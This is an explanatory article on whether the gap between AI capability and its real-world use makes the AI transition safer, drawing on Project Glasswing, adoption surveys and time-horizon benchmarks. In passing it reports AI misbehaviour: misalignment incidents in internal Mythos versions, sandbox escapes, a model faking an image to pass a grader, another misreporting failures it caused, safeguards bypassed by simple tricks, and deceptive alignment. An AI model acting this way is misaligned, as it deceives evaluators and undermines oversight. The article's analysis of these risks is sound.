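# Whether a gap between AI capability and its impact makes the AI transition safer or more dangerous

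## What is the gap between AI capability and impact?

The gap between AI capability and impact is the difference between what AI systems can do and what they change in the world. The discussion mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text, then train them further to carry out tasks, from drafting a letter to writing and testing software over many hours. The models have improved quickly, while the people and organisations that could use them have changed more slowly. In a Microsoft article, Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, warns against assuming that better models will be deployed quickly everywhere. Developers also have stronger models than the ones they sell, sometimes for months.

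People who work on AI safety and policy disagree about whether the gap is reassuring. Some think slow uptake gives researchers time to make models more reliable, governments time to write rules, and firms time to adjust. Others think unused capability builds up and could come into use all at once, after a quiet period in which nobody learned much. Part of the dispute arises because people use "gap" to mean several different things.

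### One capability, from training to effect

A capability is something an AI system can do when somebody sets it up well and asks, whether or not anyone uses it for that. One example is finding flaws in software. Almost every large program contains mistakes, and a vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider break in. Attackers write exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a vulnerability, and defenders write patches, which remove it. Both have to find the vulnerability first, so a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities helps both.

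A newly trained model has capabilities but no impact yet. By early 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by members of Anthropic's security research team, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

A developer can deploy a model internally, to its own staff, or publicly, to customers. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after the company reviewed its alignment, or whether it pursues the aims its developers intend. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the review lasted 24 hours and that the most worrying behaviour came to light only later, while staff were using the model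 under monitoring. Anthropic had found it hard to test long tasks with network access in advance.

Anthropic added a step before the usual public release. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could search important software for flaws. This is called trusted access, which means that a developer gives a model to vetted users before, or instead of, the general public. Anthropic reasoned that the capabilities that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it valuable for fixing flaws. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic still kept the model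 from the public because, it said, no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse.

Access went from a handful of organisations to everyone in under three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. A week later, the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. But the public version does not handle questions about cybersecurity and biology, which Claude passes to a different model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

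Diffusion is the spread of a technology through people, firms and institutions, including the changes they make to use it. In this case, somebody has to confirm that a suspected flaw is real and report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write a patch, and users have to install it. Much of the software is open-source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code, and volunteers often maintain it.

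By 2 November, fewer than two in a hundred of the findings produced by Anthropic's models had led to a known patch. According to the company's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the models had produced 37,966 findings, and the company had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity puts the number fixed at only 217. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered the report. Neither number covers flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products without announcing it, so both probably understate the project's overall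 effect, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

Most of the delay comes from work that people have to do. Anthropic said in October that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). If Anthropic sends out the rest unchecked, software maintainers have to check them instead. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

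A comparison from May also suggests that a weaker model can have more effect than a stronger one when there are fewer steps between its output and its use. Anthropic counted 75 patches among the 530 serious flaws it had reported to open-source projects. In three weeks, business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but publicly available model, had patched over 2,100 flaws. The counts are not directly comparable because the larger one is not limited to serious flaws. But Anthropic attributes the difference to the businesses fixing their own code, which they could do without anyone else's cooperation.

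Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divide the path from capability to impact into four stages. Developers build models, then turn them into products; users learn to work with the products; and organisations and laws change to accommodate them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stage to be the least predictable, because it often requires many parties to act together. In software security, for example, a person who finds a flaw conventionally gives the maintainer about 90 days to fix it before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's own window to 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027, because when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic can change its policy alone, but getting thousands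 of volunteer projects to patch three times as fast is much harder.

Even a patch is only a step towards impact, because the final goal is fewer successful attacks, and a count of patches does not measure that.

### Three gaps

The *adoption gap* is the difference between what released models can do and what people and organisations use them for. It can shrink without any advance in capability. For example, "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had been available for nearly a year when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, but hardly anyone used them, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology*. GPT-5 chose automatically when to think, and the use of thinking rose sharply.

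The *internal-public gap* is the difference between the best model a developer uses internally and the best model the public can use. For Mythos Preview it lasted about fifteen weeks, from the start of internal use in February to the release of Fable 5 in June. Withholding the model limited what attackers could use, but it also meant that independent researchers, journalists and most governments had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners chose to publish. The release narrowed the internal-public gap for other uses but left it open for cybersecurity, because Fable 5 does not do that work. It also widened the adoption gap, because people could now buy a much stronger model but had not yet changed their habits.

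The *open-weight lag* is the time between when a capability first appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in a model anyone can download and run. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a developer that publishes them gives up control over who uses the model and how. The lag limits how long withholding a closed model can keep its capabilities from the public. In September 2026, about five months after the Mythos announcement, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could also build exploits from start to finish. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in that comparison, but an outside estimate of the lag is similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the best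 closed models stood about half a year earlier, on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI.

So by the autumn anyone could download a capability that Anthropic's public model still blocked. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it says finds flaws better than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Attackers can get closer to the capabilities of last spring's best models even as the newest models move further ahead of them.

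### Where "overhang" comes from

An overhang is a stock of unused capability that could come into use quickly once some barrier falls. The word comes from an older idea, the hardware overhang, which Orange Pill Wiki's *Deployment Overhang* defines as a state in which hardware is more capable than existing algorithms can fully use. Suppose chips get cheaper every year while nobody knows how to write a program that thinks well. The longer it takes to find that program, the more computing power is available when someone does, and they can immediately run many copies of it at high speed. Little seems to change during the delay, but each year of it makes the eventual jump larger.

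After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people began to speak of a "capability overhang", as NEXT Conference's *Capability overhang, or the future of AI* (2023) recounts. The term meant that AI had capabilities people had not yet found uses for. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them.

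OpenAI's definition describes a shortfall but leaves out suddenness, which was central to the earlier idea of a hardware overhang. In that case, the only thing missing was an algorithm, which can spread as easily as a file. Some barriers to using AI can also disappear quickly. For example, a single product update removed the menu that had kept people from choosing a thinking model. The limited working hours of volunteer maintainers would take longer to overcome. A gap is an overhang only to the extent that its barriers can fall fast, and much of the disagreement about safety depends on how many of them can.

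### The two positions

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that the gap makes the transition safer. In "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when developers build it. Many steps separate development from deployment, and each gives companies, regulators and users a chance to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on such systems are external. Anthropic makes a narrower claim with Project Glasswing, which concerns a few months' head start for defenders rather than the slow pace of the whole economy. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

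Different people have made parts of the case that the gap makes the transition more dangerous. OpenAI wants to shrink the adoption gap by widening access. Its stated reasons are mainly economic, but it also writes that it takes a community of users to discover what the tools can do. That point also supports iterative deployment, the practice of releasing stronger models in small steps so that developers and society can learn from each one. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives great weight to AI that builds better AI. That process could run inside a laboratory without any customers. If it did, slow adoption elsewhere would not restrain it, and delayed release would hide it. On this view, a calm economy is weak evidence about what is happening at the frontier.

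These positions conflict less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss the adoption gap, while Alexander's worry concerns the internal-public gap. Slow adoption could be protective at the same time as secret internal use is hazardous. They mainly disagree about whether limits outside the laboratory would still constrain an AI system that had become very capable inside it.

### Safer from what?

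"Safer" can mean a lower risk of at least four things. *Misuse* is people using AI to do harm, such as breaking into hospitals' computers. *Misaligned AI* is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Concentration of power* is a company, a government or a small group using AI that others lack to gain control over them. *Economic shock* is jobs and firms disappearing faster than people can adjust.

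A gap can lower one of these risks and raise another. While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the risk of misuse was lower than it would have been after an open release. But only Anthropic and about 50 chosen partners had a tool that could find ways into software that billions of people depend on, which concentrated power even if all of them behaved well. Nearly all the severe misalignment incidents with the model involved earlier internal versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, so withholding it from the public did not prevent them, though it did keep those versions away from customers.

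Economic shock depends most on the adoption gap and how it closes. If firms adopt AI one department at a time over many years, workers can retrain and schools can change what they teach. If the barriers to adoption all fall at about the same time, people will have much less time to adjust, and few will have had a reason to prepare while adoption was slow.

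## How much AI capability is available but unused?

Nobody has measured the adoption gap directly, because that would mean finding out what released models could do in every workplace that might use them. Researchers instead make partial estimates by comparing heavy users with typical ones, listing tasks that AI could speed up, trying models on paid work, and surveying workers and firms. The results of each method point to a large gap. It is much less clear how much of it people could close with existing models.

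### Heavy users and typical users

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares customers on the same paid plan, ChatGPT Plus. To estimate how much each customer asks of the model, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the units of text that a thinking model produces before its answer. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message, so heavy users also sent at least about twice as many messages. OpenAI employees averaged fifteen times the median customer's total, not counting their work in Codex, the company's coding tool.

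Reasoning tokens measure how much reasoning a model does, which is different from the value of the result. Someone who wants a recipe needs little reasoning and may already be getting everything they want, while someone else may use thousands of tokens on a question the model gets wrong. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the upper limit of what the tools can do. The comparison with employees also compares an average with a median, and a few extreme users can pull an average up. Most customers probably don't have fifteen times as much work to give a model as they do now, even if they know how to use it, whereas OpenAI's staff build AI for a living.

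Differences in need are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's figures on tools. Among monthly users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the paid business version, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Not everyone needs data analysis, but nearly all office jobs sometimes require looking something up. These users had access that their employers were paying for, and at least some of them could probably have got more from the product without a better model.

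OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, presents the research alongside an expansion of that programme in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026). OpenAI also found that leading countries use three times as much reasoning per Plus subscriber as lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages. OpenAI points out that the $20 monthly subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually keen users. We therefore can't infer much from the averages about how most Pakistanis or Vietnamese use AI.

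### Tasks that AI could speed up

Another method compares the work tasks that AI could speed up with the tasks people use it for. The US government's O*NET database lists the tasks that make up about 800 occupations. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored such tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. A task scored 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it needed additional software, and 0 otherwise. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, compared these scores with records of how people use Claude at work.

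According to the scores, 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are theoretically feasible for AI, but Claude's observed coverage was 33%. Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations with no coverage at all. The theoretical scores do seem to separate feasible tasks from infeasible ones, since 97% of the tasks people used Claude for were ones Eloundou and colleagues had rated feasible.

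But only part of the 61-point gap between 94% and 33% is unused capability. Massenkoff and McCrory give full weight to tasks that people hand over entirely to Claude and half weight to tasks they do with its help, so an occupation where everybody used Claude to help with every task would have only 50% coverage. They also count only Claude, so a programmer's use of ChatGPT adds nothing to coverage. Both choices make the gap look bigger. The theoretical scores make it look smaller, because they date from early 2023 and leave out capabilities that models have gained since, and nobody knows which error is larger.

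The records also cannot show why people don't use AI for a task rated feasible. For example, Eloundou and colleagues gave authorising drug refills the top score, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude doing it. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that the law, specialised software, the need for a human check or the model's own limits can hold back use. Where the model's own limits are the reason, there is no unused capability.

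### Models on paid work

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by giving models real work and asking people to judge the results. OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, most of which result in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 reached the level of industry experts on about 70% of the tasks.

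More recent GDPval results are harder to compare with human performance. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs its own version of GDPval and gives Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 1866, with two competitors at 1857 and 1856. These scores rank the models against one another, so they show that several developers now have about equally good models for this kind of work, but not how often those models match a professional.

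The Remote Labor Index gives a much lower estimate. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale Labs collected 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects were together worth $144,000, according to The Decoder, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators judge whether the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached about 16%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%. US export controls cut the test short at 218 projects, but Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others.

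GPT-5.2 matched experts on about 70% of GDPval tasks but matched freelancers on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects, so an estimate of unused capability depends heavily on which test it uses. Much of the difference probably comes from the work itself, since a freelance project can require a working 3D model or a video timed to a voiceover, while many GDPval tasks need only a good document. Brand and Burnham (2026) review both tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and expect models to become more useful as their scores rise. But they find the tasks so self-contained that a high score would not mean a model could take over a whole profession.

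Better models account for only part of the sixfold rise since October. For the latest round, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center found that the second agent improved the results. Few customers set a model up so carefully, so the index measures something close to full capability, and a typical user of Fable 5 is likely to get worse results.

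Tests that rely on automatic scoring may overstate how much AI capability is unused. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was missing from its 3D model. The judge would have had to open and explore the 3D file to notice, and current AI models are weak at operating that kind of software.

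### What surveys count

Surveys show how many people use AI but little about what they use it for. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Regular use at work is less common. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing.

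These percentages describe different groups, so they do not contradict one another. An employee can use ChatGPT at a company that would not call itself an AI user. The percentages also do not distinguish shallow use from deep use, since a firm that drafts one advertisement with AI and a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around it can both answer yes. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) measures something closer to impact. It found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no higher than before, even though models had improved a great deal.

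That flat result could mean that unused capability is growing, or that models are doing better on tests without becoming much more useful to most companies. Surveys alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### How a constant lag produces a growing gap

The gap can grow even if organisations keep adopting new models as quickly as they do now, because the frontier is moving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a way to measure the frontier's progress. It pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long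 the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people.

Suppose the best public models have a horizon of H hours and this doubles every d months. L months ago, the best horizon was H divided by 2^(L/d). An organisation that is L months behind therefore works with this fraction of the frontier horizon:

1 / 2^(L/d)

METR's original *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. The table shows how many times longer the frontier horizon is than that of an organisation lagging behind it.

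| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |

A company that is always a year behind had about a third of the frontier horizon at the old pace of progress. The same lag now leaves it with about a tenth, and it would have to cut that lag to about six months to get back to a third. The same arithmetic applies to models that developers keep to themselves, so a fifteen-week wait like the one for Mythos Preview now equals nearly one doubling of the horizon.

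A company can lag even when it uses the newest model. Many subscriptions switch customers to new models automatically, but people keep asking for what the previous model could do. In that case, L is the age of their habits, which is harder to measure than the age of a model, and twelve months is only an illustration.

The doubling time is the better-established part of the formula. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of 10% in the current doubling time would put the one-year ratio between 8 and 13. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a further bias from METR timing more skilled people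 on the harder tasks.

A rough check against past measurements gives a ratio of between five and six, compared with ten from the formula. In November, the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours. A year earlier, the leading model was Claude Opus 4.5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about five hours. However, METR had changed its tasks in between, and single measurements at this length are very uncertain. For example, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

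A tenfold difference in horizon also need not mean a tenfold difference in what a company can do. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, and difficulty rose more regularly outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's horizons are well past that range, so a company that falls behind by a given ratio now misses more capability than it would have when models handled tasks of a few minutes.

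### Do people leave models unused because they are unreliable?

A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. Few employers would keep a person who failed that often. If they avoid AI for the same reason, less usable capability is going unused than the benchmarks suggest, and making the models easier to buy or training staff to use them would not increase use much.

The freelance projects show how frequent failure can erase a cost advantage. The projects were worth $600 each on average, and the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. But with a success rate of 15.8%, a client who spent the full $150 every time would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, and would still need somebody to find it among the failures. The real cost would be lower, since many projects don't use the whole budget. It would also fall sharply if the client could tell in advance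 which projects Fable 5 does well.

The writer Ramez Naam makes the broadest version of the objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He converts models' general benchmark scores into time horizons and compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how agents perform inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's is about 12 minutes.

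This is better evidence than a survey of ordinary firms would be. OpenAI's researchers have the newest models, know how to use them and have every reason to use them, so the usual barriers to adoption can't explain much of the failure. It is less clear how far the numbers apply to other companies, because Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be further ahead. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents became more useful.

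OpenAI's own account is more favourable. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company reported that its agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often. It also announced an automated "research intern" that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with Naam's figure of twelve minutes, because that figure is for work that succeeds four times in five, while an intern has someone to notice mistakes and send the work back.

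The kind of task also matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI measured this in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much work a given company could hand over to AI.

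Models are most reliable on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR's November update added tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers improve models partly by having them attempt problems repeatedly and rewarding correct answers. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but less well for choosing a research question, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

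Much of the capability that appears to be available but unused is therefore too unreliable to use, but not all of it. Unreliability can explain why a client would not give Fable 5 an architecture project, but it can't easily explain why one in eight regular users of a business subscription has never tried search, or why hardly anyone used thinking models until OpenAI stopped making people select them. The unused capability that people could use today is probably concentrated in coding, data analysis and other work where mistakes are easy to catch, so estimates that apply coding benchmarks to the whole economy are likely to be far too high.

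That usable stock can also change quickly when models improve. Epoch AI tested leading models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research, and marked them as it would mark a colleague. The best two met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but every task would still have gone back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models did not reach the employee standard either.

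Epoch had already removed chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. A model that does a task 65% well saves some labour, but a person still has to find and fix its mistakes. Once the model does the task well enough, the employer can hand it over. If many tasks are close to that point, a fairly small improvement in the models could add a lot of usable capability within months, whether or not employers are ready to use it.

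## Why might slow adoption make the transition safer?

An employer that delays using a new AI capability also delays any harm from its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor built a general argument on this in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. Regulators, managers and customers can refuse or ask for changes during the steps between building a model and using it, such as reorganising a workplace or showing that a medical product is safe.

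Those steps take time however fast the models improve. If a hospital takes two years to test and approve new software, a better model does not make the hospital's approval committee meet more often. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and worry much more about how people deploy models than about how fast developers improve them.

### Speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor call the causes of delay "speed limits", and their best evidence for them comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a child will be abused. Most of the software applied regression, a decades-old statistical technique, to a few hand-picked facts about each person. None of it, as far as they found, used transformers, the type of model behind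 ChatGPT. They think safety is a major reason for this delay, because it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave outside its tests.

The main example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. That information wasn't available when the tool had to warn doctors before they acted.

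The Epic case shows why hospitals should be careful with complex models, but it is weak evidence that they are careful, because the tool was already in use when its failures came to light. The list of 50 applications is better evidence of slow adoption, although it covers software that institutions buy and install, unlike a chatbot that a doctor can open on a phone.

Development also takes longer when practice can hurt people. The program AlphaZero learned chess in only a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game harms no one. Developers of self-driving cars also improve their systems through practice, but each round has to be safe enough for real roads, and the process has taken more than two decades.

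Narayanan and Kapoor think gradual adoption would also catch some misaligned AI, because a system has to do well at small jobs before an organisation trusts it with large ones. A robot that shoplifts when its owner sends it out for paperclips is unlikely to end up running a factory. But a deceptively aligned system, which behaves well until it has enough power to behave badly, would pass the small jobs too if it hid its aims well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deceptive alignment as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and during deployment. Slow adoption makes that work easier if warning signs appear while the stakes are low, and some do, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

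### Using the time

Slow adoption gives people time to prepare, but they still have to use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. By this definition, a bank adapts when it teaches its staff to recognise forged messages, even if the models that produce them spread as fast as before. Delaying a model's release does not count as adaptation, because it reduces harm by slowing diffusion.

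Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more over time because restrictions on models become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, by one estimate. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes a chain of events with five stages, which are the development of a capability, its diffusion, its use, an initial harm and a wider impact. Society can adapt at the last three stages by avoiding the harmful use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its effects. In one example, a criminal uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick a particular person. The criminal wants to break into an arms manufacturer's computers and sell the information on them to a foreign state.

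To *avoid* the attack, the manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can make punishment more likely. To *defend* against it, the manufacturer can train staff to spot such emails, install software that flags them, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. As a *remedy* in case the thief gets in anyway, the manufacturer can keep false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't tell which designs to trust. Governments can also make it less attractive for the company's engineers to work for the foreign state, which may need their unwritten knowledge to build the weapon.

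Most of these measures are ordinary work for a company or government and don't require solving a scientific problem first, so a few extra months could make a real difference. But someone has to assess the risks, assess the possible responses, and then implement them and measure whether they work, repeating the process as the threat changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe this as a three-step cycle and call a society's capacity to keep it going "resilience".

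A simple inequality shows when a delay helps. Let W be the time from the first warning to the first serious attack, S the time before the manufacturer starts to prepare, and P the time its preparations take. It is ready if:

S + P ≤ W

Suppose a manufacturer needs nine months to prepare for an attack that comes in twelve months. It will be ready if it starts within the first three months. If it waits for the attack, it will be ready nine months too late, even if the attack comes a year later. Slower diffusion gives people more time to prepare, but this doesn't help if they delay starting by the same amount.

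People often put off preparing. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The obstacles they name include poor communication between sectors, institutions without enough money or expertise, and countries that fail to coordinate. But preparation can start early. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding vulnerabilities had spread widely.

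Being able to trace a harm to its cause may help legislators more than extra time does. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Social media has been in wide use for many years, but regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this partly to the difficulty of proving that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They expect the same difficulty with some uses of AI. For those uses, years of slow adoption could fail to produce the evidence that legislators need.

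Firms need time to experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the history of electrification, in which the productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. They came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers, which they could learn to do only by experimenting. A firm that ignores AI for five years may have almost as much to work out afterwards as it did before.

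### A brake that depends on speed

Anton Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* (2025) that deployment also affects the pace of AI development, which the argument so far has taken as given. He expects rapid progress to create friction that then slows it, as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room gets too warm.

Developers themselves are one source of friction. A research company that suddenly has hundreds of millions of customers has to hire customer service, marketing and legal staff, and Leicht thinks a larger, product-minded company is likely to innovate less. He considers this the weakest of the effects he describes.

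Computing power is a more concrete constraint. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so each year's supply is mostly fixed well in advance. A chip can't answer customers' questions and train a new model at the same time. In Leicht's example, AI agents can work for twice as long and people use them twice as much, which quadruples the computing power required. If models also became three times as efficient that year, customers would still need a third more computing power than before.

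The remaining friction is political. Leicht contrasts the automation of weaving, which was sudden and led to violent uprisings, with that of agriculture, which was slow enough for people to move to cities and find other work. He expects fast deployment of AI to produce a backlash that politicians can't ignore, even if they believe they are in a race with China.

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption is protective, but Leicht's computing argument implies that fast adoption is what slows AI research. If customers are slow to use AI, developers have more chips left for research, at least as long as investors keep paying for them. Slow adoption could therefore delay harm in the wider economy while allowing faster progress inside the laboratory. Relying on political backlash for safety also has a serious drawback, because backlash usually starts after people have been hurt.

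The evidence since Leicht wrote does not yet show adoption frictions slowing AI progress. By November 2026, METR's estimate of how long AI's time horizon takes to double on mostly software tasks had fallen to about half its original figure, even as more people used AI. Progress might have been faster still without the frictions, and Leicht expects them to slow progress most when it is faster than it was in 2025.

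Leicht also lists ways the brake could fail. AI could speed up research enough to overcome the friction, or help people build chips faster and manage the disruption better. Developers, perhaps with government backing, could also stop releasing new capabilities and keep improving their models in private. He doubts they could do this for long, because investors will want real-world results before they fund ever larger projects. But he accepts that people who expect software alone to produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI, may find his model unpersuasive.

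### Is AI spreading slowly?

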